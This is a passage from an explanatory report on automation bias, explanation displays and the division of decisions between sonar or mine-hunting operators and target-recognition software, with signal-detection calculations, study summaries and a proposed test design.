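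Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid without properly checking the underlying data. In the hostile-ship experiment, participants agreed with the aid 71% of the time when it was wrong. Patton and colleagues argue that this was not blind agreement, because 71% is lower than the aid's 87% reliability. It is more useful to compare the 71% with the rate of agreement when the aid was right, which was roughly 89% based on the published averages. Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still accepted most of the bad advice.

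After a classifier labels thirty fishing vessels correctly in a row, a sonar analyst might stop opening the DEMON display and then accept the label when the classifier calls a merchant ship a fishing vessel. Time pressure makes this more likely, because checking is the easiest step to skip.

Automation bias can also affect contacts that the software leaves unmarked. In the earlier example of a channel with 10 mines among 1,000 contacts, the software left about 940 unmarked, including one mine. Looking at each for three seconds would take 47 minutes. A mine hunter who skips them will miss the mine, and a display that explains only alarms can't help the mine hunter find it.

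Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention during a long search for rare signals, and it can happen without any automation. An analyst who has watched an empty waterfall display for three hours may look at a faint new track and not notice it. The analyst may also come to expect no tracks, and so require stronger evidence before reporting one. An aid could help by drawing attention to the track, but if the analyst starts waiting for alerts instead of watching the display, any track the aid misses is more likely to go unseen.

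This account of a sonar watch is an inference, because neither the hostile-ship session nor the vehicle experiment involved a long wait for a rare signal. The session lasted about 45 minutes and the experiment two hours.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, feedback telling participants to take their time and check the display did not improve accuracy. What people expect of an aid may matter more. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants knew in advance how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one.

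### Asking the software why

One way to save reading time is to give explanations only on request. MIRIAM, a chat window that runs beside SeeByte's mission display, does this for underwater vehicles. To build it, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (*Explain Yourself*, 2018) had an expert watch videos of missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing, then turned these comments into a decision tree.

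When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission so far and lists the possible reasons, each marked as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low confidence (below 40%). At first it might give two reasons with medium confidence, that the vehicle is surfacing for a satellite position fix or that it is rising to a safe depth. If the operator asks again after more data has arrived, it may give only one, with high confidence. Operators can also ask why something is not happening. The answer might be, for example, that the vehicle is not allowed to take a position fix on this leg of the mission.

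These explanations come from an expert's account of the vehicle, not from its program, so they may not accurately reflect how the program works. The risk would be greater if developers used the same method to explain a neural network that classifies sounds.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018, *Explainable Autonomy*) tested how much detail explanations should give by showing three mission videos to 21 people who worked with AUVs or their software. Seven saw every possible reason in detail, seven saw only the most likely reason in detail, and seven saw every reason in brief. For example, the brief version gave one reason simply as a satellite position fix, while the detailed versions added that the fix came just before a survey and would improve the survey's data.

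| Explanation | Understood how AUVs work (1 to 7) | Understood what the AUVs were doing (1 to 7) | Worth reading (1 to 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 77% |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.62 | 68% |
| Every reason, in brief | 5.57 | 6.14 | 6.24 | 72% |

The brief list scored significantly higher than the other two versions on both measures of understanding. The versions did not differ significantly in trust or in whether the explanations were worth reading. In one video, the most likely reason changed between two answers. People who had seen only one reason could think the software had reversed its conclusion, while the others already knew about the alternative.

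The scores are participants' ratings of their own understanding, and nobody had to make a decision or type a question. The results also combine three ratings from each person, so there are fewer independent opinions than ratings. Still, a short list of alternatives suits sonar, where the main rival class often matters more than further detail about the most likely one. For the mislabelled freighter, an analyst could ask "Why not a merchant ship?" and read "No shaft line found at 1.5 Hz; heavy noise below 2 Hz". From the second half, the analyst can tell that the missing line is weak evidence against a merchant ship.

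Explanations on request depend on people knowing when to ask. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants in the uncrewed-vehicle task could choose the fuller display for each mission. They chose it on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but the risk attached to a decision made no difference. They were no more accurate with the choice than with a fixed display. At the same rate, a mine hunter would open explanations for 246 of the 600 contacts and spend about eight minutes reading instead of twenty. That saves time, but the mine hunter might never recheck a wrong label on a contact that looks easy.

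### What to show at once

No sonar experiment has tested which information should appear immediately and which can wait. The following division is an inference from the studies above and from the questions operators have about a contact.

| When | What to show | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The proposed class, its main rival and the chance of each | The operator can see whether the contact needs more time |
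| At once | A mark on the strongest evidence in the image or spectrogram | Showing people where to look can shorten their search |
| At once | A short warning about unfamiliar data or heavy noise | An operator who has no doubts will not ask for it |
| On request | Brief reasons for the class and against its rival | These take time to read and matter mainly when the answer is in doubt |
| On request | Heat maps and recordings of similar vessels | The operator has to study them and compare them with the contact |
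| After the watch | Training data and records of past errors | Developers and instructors have time to use them |

The mark on the evidence has a cost, because it may keep the operator from looking elsewhere. It should therefore be easy to hide.

The display should also open some explanations unprompted. Participants in the vehicle experiment did not ask for more information when the stakes were higher, so a sonar operator might not either. If the label is "fishing vessel" and the main alternative is a submarine, the evidence that would distinguish them should appear automatically, even when the classifier puts the chance of a submarine at only 5%.

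When a torpedo is suspected, the operator may have time for only a few words of explanation. The bearing comes first, and it would then be most useful to add any ordinary cause of the sound that the software can identify immediately. On the night of the Maddox torpedo reports, that could have been "own ship turning".

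## How should decisions be divided between operator and machine?

A team can divide the work between a mine hunter and ATR software in four main ways:

- The software screens every contact, and the operator reviews only the ones it flags.
- Both judge every contact separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers.
- The operator judges first, then sees the software's answer and may change their mind.
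- The software takes some contacts and the operator takes others, depending on which of them handles that kind better.

How an explanation is used depends on how decisions are divided between the operator and the software. How much the team gains depends largely on whether the two make the same mistakes.

### Two simple rules

Suppose an operator has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and the software has rates of 0.90 and 0.20. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to miss a mine that the software missed than one the software detected.

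If the team counts a contact as a mine when either of them reports one, it misses a mine only when both miss it:

H = 1 − (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.985

F = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.28

If both have to report a mine, the rates multiply:

H = 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765

F = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

In a channel with 10 mines among 1,000 contacts, the average results would be:

| Who has to report a mine | H | F | d′ | Mines found | False alarms |
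|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 8.5 | 99 |
| Software alone | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | 9.0 | 198 |
| Either | 0.985 | 0.28 | 2.75 | 9.9 | 277 |
| Both | 0.765 | 0.02 | 2.78 | 7.7 | 20 |

The two rules raise d′ by about the same amount but move the response criterion in opposite directions. The "either" rule detects nearly every mine, but divers have to inspect almost three times as many harmless objects as they would with the operator alone. The "both" rule avoids most of those dives but leaves two or three mines in the channel.

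### Weighing the evidence

Both rules throw information away, because a hesitant "mine" counts as much as a confident one. The team can do better by combining the strength of the evidence. Let x₁ be the strength of the operator's evidence for a mine and x₂ the software's. Each varies with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless objects and d₁ or d₂ for mines. If the team adds them with weights a₁ and a₂, the total is higher for mines by a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ on average, and its standard deviation is √(a₁² + a₂²). The team's sensitivity is therefore

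d′ = (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂) / √(a₁² + a₂²)

This is largest when each weight is proportional to that judge's own d′. Setting a₁ = d₁ and a₂ = d₂ gives

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²) = √(2.32² + 2.12²) ≈ 3.14

Ideal weighting would find 86% of the mines instead of 76.5% at the false-alarm rate of the "both" rule, 0.02. It would cut the false alarms from 277 to about 164 at the hit rate of the "either" rule, 0.985. The exact weights hardly matter in this example because the operator and the software are almost equally good, so equal weights also give about 3.14.

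Shared errors reduce the gain. A half-buried mine casts hardly any shadow for either judge to see, and a boulder of the right size can fool both. If ρ is the correlation between the random variation in x₁ and in x₂, the best possible sensitivity is

d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

This falls to 2.57 with ρ = 0.5 and to 2.36 with ρ = 0.8, barely above the operator's 2.32. The simple rules also help less. In the extreme case, the operator misses every mine that the software misses, and every boulder that fools the operator also fools the software. The "either" rule then gives the same results as the software alone, and the "both" rule the same as the operator alone.

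An explanation can lead an operator to repeat the machine's error. Operators in Mackie's study heard clues that fitted whatever vessel type the researchers suggested. Similarly, if a heat map persuades a mine hunter that a dip in the sand is a mine's shadow, the mine hunter's report does not independently confirm the machine's.

### When the software screens

If the operator reviews only flagged contacts, the team reports a mine only when the software flags it and the operator agrees. In the example, the operator reviews 207 contacts instead of 1,000, but the team's hit rate is 0.765 and could never exceed the software's 0.90, however skilled the operator is.

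Developers can reduce this loss by lowering the software's criterion. At the same d′ of 2.12, raising the hit rate to 0.99 raises the false-alarm rate to about 0.58. The operator then reviews about 585 contacts, and the team finds 84% of the mines. Screening therefore saves less labour when the software is set to miss fewer mines.

Bedrock Ocean Exploration, a Californian company that surveys the seabed with autonomous underwater vehicles, now uses this arrangement. The details come from the company's own press release, *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (Seapower Magazine, 2026). When a vehicle finishes a survey line, its onboard software looks for debris, infrastructure and possible unexploded ordnance, typically in less than a minute. The vehicle then surfaces and sends each contact's position and side-scan image ashore.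 Bedrock says the whole process usually takes less than five minutes, while recovering, processing and reviewing the data traditionally can take days to months.

Analysts ashore can compare each detection with and without the model's interpretation, then accept, reject or annotate it. Only analysts who start with the plain image can form an opinion largely independent of the model, and even they know it flagged something. The vehicles also send summaries of what their side-scan sonar, echosounder and magnetometer recorded, which may help analysts notice an object the software missed. As with SensorMAX, the analysts' decisions are used to retrain the model. But if analysts mostly judge flagged contacts, retraining will correct false alarms more readily than misses.

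Explanations can speed up the review of flagged contacts, but the operator would gain more from knowing where the software is weak. In the example, the software leaves 793 contacts unflagged, one of which is a mine. Checking 100 of them at random would find the mine about one time in eight. The chance is better if the operator can concentrate on the kinds of seabed where the software misses mines most often, such as those revealed by Guerneve's simulated mines.

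### When the operator judges separately or first

Separate judgments keep the errors as independent as the images allow. With the same rates, the operator and the software would agree on about 740 of the 1,000 contacts:

| Answers | Contacts | Mines among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both "mine" | 27 | 7.7 |
| One "mine", one "harmless" | 260 | 2.2 |
| Both "harmless" | 713 | 0.15 |

A disputed contact has just under a 1% chance of being a mine, close to the 1% it had before anyone looked, because the operator's and the software's answers nearly cancel out. Explanations are most useful for these 260 contacts. An explanation may point to a faint shadow that the operator overlooked, or show that the software relied on a shadow the operator knows was stretched by a slope. Explaining only these contacts would also cut the time spent reading explanations by about three-quarters.

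The operator still has to examine every contact, so the arrangement saves no labour. It suits a small number of important contacts better than a long survey.

If the operator judges first and then sees the software's answer, the first judgment is still independent, but the operator, rather than a rule, settles any disagreement. The navy can record the operator's answers before and after the advice and count how often it turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. The final result depends on how well operators combine the advice with their own judgment.

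### How far people fall short of the ideal

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's aided decisions with ideal weighting and with simpler strategies. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images of random orange and blue dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The difference was slight, since each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, and learned after each one whether they were right.

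The aid was right 93% of the time, with a d′ of 3, and participants knew its accuracy. Its answer appeared for a second before each image. In two of the experiments, the answer included a number, as in "Orange 2.14", that was higher when the aid's evidence was stronger.

With orange as the target, participants in the first experiment had a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14 on their own. With the aid, these rates were 0.90 and 0.10. The aid alone would have had rates of about 0.93 and 0.07, so participants would have done better by copying it every time. Across the three experiments, the aid raised d′ by 0.54. Ideal weighting would have raised it by about 1.54, so people achieved roughly a third of the possible gain.

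| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus participants' actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight each judge's evidence by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Weight both judges' evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Adjust the criterion ideally after the aid's answer | +0.69 |
| Report a target if either judge does | +0.46 |
| Always follow the better judge | +0.29 |
| Copy the aid 93% of the time, otherwise decide alone | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

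Participants' sensitivity was closest to what they would have achieved by copying the aid 93% of the time, but their answers didn't follow that pattern. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people adjusted their criterion after the aid's answer, but not by enough. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, shows how to find the best adjustment when a miss and a false alarm are equally costly:

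c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the chance of a target given the aid's answer, and d′ is the person's own sensitivity. After the aid answered "orange", p was 0.93 and the best criterion for these participants averaged −1.19, but their actual criterion averaged −0.54. After "blue", the best criterion averaged 1.19 and their actual criterion averaged 0.60. Participants shifted their criterion in the right direction both times, but only about half as far as they should have. A mine hunter who did the same would still demand too clear a shadow after a reliable alarm.

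The number that showed the strength of the aid's evidence made no detectable difference. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with the number, and by 0.55 in the one without it. People could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low. They may not have done so partly because nobody told them what counts as high. A value such as 2.14 means little without knowing the usual range, whereas Spain's participants saw confidence as a percentage and did change their answers with it. However, a better format may not be enough. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how the aid's cue appeared and reported no effect on how much people depended on the aid.

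It may not matter much either whether operators see the aid's answer before or after the image. Showing the answer first could have influenced what participants saw, but Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2006 experiment in which people depended on automation to a similar degree whether the cue or the image came first. This weakens the case for making operators judge first, although Mackie's results suggest that the order could still affect which clues they notice.

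### Better aids and harder tasks

A more reliable aid offers people a larger potential benefit, but they also leave more of that benefit unused. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and found that the two better ones improved discrimination. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), reports that people came closest to the ideal with the least reliable aid. This doesn't show that they used it skilfully, because the best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it.

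*Leaving money on the table* describes a later experiment with 127 people that varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. This is discouraging for sonar, since operators need advice most on difficult contacts. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people used an aid similarly inefficiently when comparing pictures of faces, so the problem isn't limited to coloured dots.

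The shortfall in sonar may still be smaller than 1.00. In the dot experiments, the aid's errors were independent of the participants' by design, which made the ideal unusually high. When an operator and a classifier tend to make the same errors, the classifier can add less accuracy, so using it poorly has a smaller effect.

### Predicting the benefit before building the aid

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers can roughly predict aided performance by assuming that people copy the aid as often as it is right. If half the contacts were mines, the software in the earlier example would be right 85% of the time. The prediction is then:

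H = 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.89

F = 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.10 ≈ 0.19

These rates give a d′ of about 2.14, slightly worse than the 2.32 the operator scored without the aid. The prediction may be too low, because the rule comes from experiments in which the aid was much better than the participants. Still, it is a reason not to add an aid just because ideal weighting would give a d′ of 3.14.

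Designers can also simulate the operator's whole job. *Modeling the Effectiveness of Tools to Assist Sonar Operators* (Matthews, Bos and colleagues, 2005) simulated a generic process of analysing sonar data, in which operators look for a pattern of base frequencies and harmonics that matches a known vessel. The simulation was used to predict how much a decision aid would improve performance, and an experiment validated the prediction, though the abstract gives no figures. Unlike the formulas for d′, a simulation can include how long each step takes. A designer could therefore estimate whether an explanation saves more search time than it takes to read before anyone builds the display.

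### Do teams beat their better member?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments covered many tasks, from classifying images to writing text, and yielded 370 comparisons. The results below use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. A positive value means the human-AI team did better than whatever it was compared with.

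| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than its better member would have done alone. The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. They illustrate this with tasks from an earlier study, two of which gave opposite results. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.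 The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This judgment mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied.

A team of operator and software has to beat its better member only if the navy could use that member alone. If the navy will not let software clear a channel alone, the team should be compared with the operator alone, and most teams do better than that. If the navy would allow it, and the software is better than the operator, adding an operator could leave more mines in the water.

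Neither explanations nor confidence information made a significant difference to team performance in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on these features and more on how teams divide the work. But this result comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which also varied in many other ways. An average effect of zero could also result from some explanations helping and others doing harm.

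Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found some evidence of this when they reanalysed the same studies. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the teams tended to do better (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback without explanations made no clear difference. This fits Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, in which people had feedback after every image and still used the aid poorly.

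Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when an explanation signals a reliable answer. The evidence is thin, because only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and no study in the set varied feedback experimentally. If they are right, sonar operators are poorly placed to learn this, because they often never find out what a contact was. A navy could partly make up for this by training operators with the explanation display on recordings of known vessels and images of identified objects.

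Newer studies have not improved the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. It estimates the team's performance at −0.35 relative to its better member, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18. That is somewhat worse than the 2024 figure, but the intervals overlap.

### Giving each the cases it handles better

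In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both judged the whole case. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts it clearly does better. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and their average result was positive but very uncertain (g = 0.22, from −0.42 to 0.87).

Mine hunters could divide the work by seabed. Suppose half the contacts lie on flat sand and half among ripples and rocks, and the judges have these invented accuracies:

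| Seabed | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sand | 95% | 90% |
| Ripples and rocks | 65% | 80% |
| All contacts | 80% | 85% |

If the software handles contacts on flat sand and the operator handles those among the ripples, the team is right 87.5% of the time, and the operator has half as many contacts to examine. Dividing the work improves accuracy only if each is better than the other on one kind of seabed. If the software scored 85% among the ripples, it would beat the operator on both kinds, and dividing the work would lower accuracy from the 90% the software would achieve alone to 87.5%.

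Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, tested several ways of dividing the work between operator and machine, using real sonar images from a mine search at sea and people acting as operators. They measured recognition against human effort, which is a fair comparison because an operator's time is limited. They argue that navies could add their strategies to existing systems at little cost or risk, and potentially gain a lot.

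*Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (Lopera Tellez, 2019) divided sonar images between expert operators and classification software according to how difficult it was to recognise objects in each area of seabed. The study mapped this difficulty using lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly gaps are spread through a texture. The images, both SAS and side-scan, came from mine-hunting exercises off the Belgian coast. A follow-up, *Underwater threat recognition* (Lopera Tellez, 2019), also considered image resolution, in three groups with pixels of up to 5 cm, 5 to 10 cm, and more than 10 cm. An object half a metre long spans at least ten pixels in the first group but fewer than five in the last, so little of its outline is visible.

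Both abstracts conclude that operators are useful in the process and that software can extend and complement their work. Neither gives figures or states whether operators or software handled the difficult seabed. Assigning it to the operator makes sense only if the operator's advantage over the software is greater there. Difficult seabed may be hard for both, and a map of difficulty doesn't show which performs better on it.

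When the software handles its share alone, explaining each label is of little use because no operator will read the explanations. The operator needs an explanation of how the work was divided, such as "Sand ripples: the software found 8 of 20 simulated mines here". An operator who sees that the ripples are much fainter than the map suggests could then hand the area back to the software. The software also needs a way to pass contacts to the operator. A lobster trap on flat sand would go to the software because the seabed is easy, even if the software had not been trained on lobster traps. A warning that the input is unfamiliar should therefore override the map and send the contact to the operator, with the reason for the transfer.

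## How should an explanation display be tested before it enters service?

Before a navy installs an explanation display, it needs to know whether operators classify contacts better with the display and whether they still notice when the software is wrong. The heat-map and VINAS experiments did not settle the second question. A test that covers both is fairly easy to design but harder to run, because it needs many examples of the software's errors and people who can rarely be spared from other duties.

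### Four versions of the display

Operators would classify comparable sets of contacts in four conditions:

| Condition | What the operator sees | What comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The sonar image or sound | – |
| Aid alone | The same, with a proposed class | The effect of the advice |
| Aid with confidence | The same, with a calibrated probability | Whether the figure helps operators choose which advice to doubt |
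| Aid with confidence and explanation | The same, with the reasons for the class | The effect of the explanation |

The last comparison matters most, because it separates the explanation's effect from the label's.

If there is time for a fifth condition, researchers could show each label with an explanation taken from another contact of the same proposed class. Operators who do as well with these explanations as with the real ones are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

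### Which contacts to include

Suppose 1% of contacts are mines and the software misses one mine in ten. To see how an operator handles 30 mines that the software missed, researchers would need 30,000 contacts, including 300 mines. At 12 seconds per contact, this would take each operator 100 hours. A practical test therefore has to contain a much higher proportion of mines than a real channel. But people who see mines often may report them more readily, so the response criterion measured in such a test may not hold at sea.

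Two kinds of session would help researchers test both how well operators catch the software's errors and how they behave when mines are rare. In the first, each condition has 200 contacts, half of them mines. Software with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 would miss 10 mines and raise 20 false alarms, which gives operators 30 errors to find. In the second, operators search 600 contacts that include six mines, at least one of which the software missed. The second session has too few mines to measure d′ (how well operators distinguish mines from other contacts) accurately, but researchers can use it to see whether operators become more cautious or stop looking at unmarked contacts. Researchers have to recalculate the displayed probabilities to suit each session's share of mines.

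The test should use errors the software makes on data it wasn't trained on. If researchers instead reversed some correct labels, the display might label a sharply outlined cylinder as a rock, and operators would catch the error too easily. For the same reason, the explanations should come from the same software.

Each condition can give operators 30 seconds per contact for half the contacts and 12 seconds for the rest. Each condition in the first session then takes 70 minutes. An explanation that helps operators at 30 seconds may worsen their performance at 12, and an average across both limits could hide this.

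### What to measure

Researchers should calculate d′ and c for each condition and time limit, and record how long operators take and how many contacts they leave unclassified. To measure appropriate reliance, they should report separately how often operators accept correct labels and how often they reject wrong ones, with separate rejection rates for missed mines and false alarms. The unaided condition is the baseline. If 60% of unaided operators recognise a particular mine, but only 20% do when the software labels it harmless, the software has made them worse at finding that mine.

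The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Performance alone can be a poor guide to workload. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment* describes a simulator for studying infantry squad leaders, in which participants worked at low, medium and high demand. The share of correct responses on one task did not change significantly, while the average angular error on another rose from 49.6 at low demand to 57.4 at medium, then was 55.0 at high. Researchers testing a sonar display should check in a pilot study that their measures change when they make the work harder. Otherwise, "no difference in workload" may only mean that the measure was insensitive.

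Trust should be reported separately from performance, because it is hard to measure and can rise when performance does not. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army programme that collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a tabletop wargame, field exercises and live firing. The researchers wrote a questionnaire for AI weapons that asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy". A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, produced four groups. One concerned the danger of the device and another how it compared with a soldier. A third contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. The researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing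 or asked two things at once.

Mezzacappa and colleagues also measured performance and reliance when 26 of the soldiers used simulated weapons in a virtual environment. A sonar test should do the same, and should keep the questionnaire out of any combined score so that a display can't pass just because operators like it.

### How a better average can hide a worse display

Suppose an operator classifies 200 contacts with the software's label and confidence, and another 200 of equal difficulty with an explanation added. The invented results are:

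| Contacts | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines the software marked | 90 | 75 | 84 |
| Mines the software missed | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Harmless objects the software left unmarked | 80 | 66 | 75 |
| Harmless objects the software marked | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 171 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85.5%. The hit rate rises from 0.82 to 0.86 and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.22 to 0.15, so d′ improves from 1.69 to 2.12, while the criterion, c, stays close to zero. The explanation looks successful on all these measures.

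But the operator now catches only 12 of the software's 30 errors, down from 19, and only two of the ten mines the software missed, down from seven. The average still improves because the operator gains 18 correct answers on the 170 contacts the software got right and loses only seven on the 30 it got wrong.

The danger appears when the software gets worse. Suppose the ship moves to a rocky seabed where the software marks only half the mines, and the operator treats its right and wrong answers as before. Out of 100 mines, the operator finds:

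- without the explanation: 50 × 75/90 + 50 × 7/10 ≈ 77
- with the explanation: 50 × 84/90 + 50 × 2/10 ≈ 57

The explanation raised the number of missed mines from 23 to 43. Based on these figures, the explanation helps the operator find more mines only where the software marks more than about 83% of them. The display passed the test because the software marked 90% of the mines in it.

A navy should therefore decide before the test how large a fall in error detection it will tolerate, and reject any display that causes a larger one, even if accuracy and d′ improve. One operator's result would be too uncertain for this decision because it rests on ten missed mines in each condition. The test needs more operators and more mines to distinguish a real fall from chance.

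### Getting more from a few operators

In a repeated-measures design, every operator works in every condition, so researchers compare each person with themselves. Suppose operators' d′ scores have a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and the correlation ρ between one person's scores in two conditions is 0.8. The standard error of the average difference between two conditions is

separate groups of n operators: √(2σ² / n)

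the same n operators in both: √[2σ²(1 − ρ) / n]

For a standard error of 0.1, a study with a separate group for each condition needs 50 operators per group, or 200 for all four. A repeated-measures study needs only ten. Few navies could release 200 sonar operators for an experiment, but ten or twelve is realistic.

The order of conditions has to vary, because operators improve with practice and get tired. Twelve operators could work in four groups of three:

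| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No aid | Aid alone | Explanation | Confidence |
| 2 | Aid alone | Confidence | No aid | Explanation |
| 3 | Confidence | Explanation | Aid alone | No aid |
| 4 | Explanation | No aid | Confidence | Aid alone |

Every condition appears once in each position and directly follows each of the others once. The four sets of contacts should rotate among the conditions, so that no operator sees a contact twice and no condition always gets the easiest set. Operators also need rest between conditions. *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions* uses data from an experiment in which every participant did three 15-minute trials, at low, normal and high workload. The researchers varied the order and left five minutes between trials for participants' physiological signals to settle.

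Varying the order of the conditions can't undo what people have learned. An operator who has seen explanations may discover that the software confuses boulders with mines, and use that knowledge later when shown only the label. The label-only condition then looks better than it would for someone who had never seen an explanation. Researchers can check for this by comparing only each person's first condition, but with three people per group they would detect only a very large effect.

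Repeated measures also can't make twelve operators from one base representative of a whole navy, or add to the variety of the software's errors. If all ten mines the software missed in a set lay half-buried at the same site, testers would learn little about mines hidden by ripples, even from 120 judgments.

### Secret recordings and novice participants

Navies keep many of the most relevant recordings secret, since a recording of a submarine can reveal how it sounds and how well the listener can hear it. Researchers without clearance have to use simulations or public recordings of merchant and fishing vessels. Even a navy with its own archive may have few examples of a rare target, and it can't use a contact in a test if nobody identified it. Secrecy also makes the results hard to check. A navy could protect its hit rates by publishing only the differences between conditions, but outsiders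 would still have to trust its choice of contacts.

Students are easier to recruit than operators, but they may gain more from an explanation and may also miss more of its errors. Their results can therefore make the display look better or worse than it would be for operators, and testing more students doesn't correct either error. It makes sense to use students to find confusing wording, slow screens and faults in the test, and save the operators for the final comparison.

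### A simulator and a game

*Performance During a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties* (Peltier, Guillory and colleagues, 2024) describes a customised passive-sonar simulator that resembles a submarine display but that novices can use with little training. Participants watched for several kinds of signal, some more obvious than others, and sorted them into categories. The researchers varied the strength and number of signals, and measured accuracy, confidence and response time. Participants made more errors when many signals appeared at the weakest strength. The abstract gives neither error rates nor the number of participants.

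The effect of display density depended on signal strength, so a test that varied only one of them could miss the conditions in which people most need help. Researchers could use the simulator to test whether an explanation still helps when the display is crowded and the signals are faint. The simulator can reproduce the visual load of a watch, but novices can learn its categories quickly, so it doesn't test the judgment an analyst develops over years of learning how freighters and trawlers sound.

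In *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, Facino, Vladescu and colleagues present a prototype game that includes sound. The player commands a stationary submarine and tries to intercept other submarines, described as poachers, whose active sonar threatens whales. The player does the jobs of sonar operator, target motion analyst and officer of the watch. Recordings of ships and whales play through headphones, and a model of how sound travels through the sea adjusts them as each source moves. The player can steer the listening beam and change its width and frequency range.

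The game's AI is given the identity of every source rather than analysing the sound, and the researchers deliberately degrade its advice and set its confidence in advance. For example, its confidence can fall when two sources cross. The researchers plan to compare no AI, a neutral AI and an empathetic AI that would adapt its support to the player's physiological signals. At least 60 people would play in all three conditions at low and high demand, and their scores would affect their pay. The paper describes the plan and the prototype but reports no results.

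A scripted AI is useful for testing reliance because researchers know exactly when it is wrong and can show every player the same error. They could add explanations to the game and see whether players reject more wrong labels. However, the scripted AI has no reasoning to explain, so researchers would have to write the explanations themselves. The game therefore can't show whether a real classifier's explanations are faithful, or whether players could cope with that classifier's errors. The planned comparison also can't measure the effect of explanations, because it varies empathy.

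### What military rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets or point them out to operators, so a classifier that proposes torpedo targets could fall under the directive as part of a weapon system. Software on an unarmed mine-hunting vehicle normally would not, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The boundary may be unclear in practice, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the categories.

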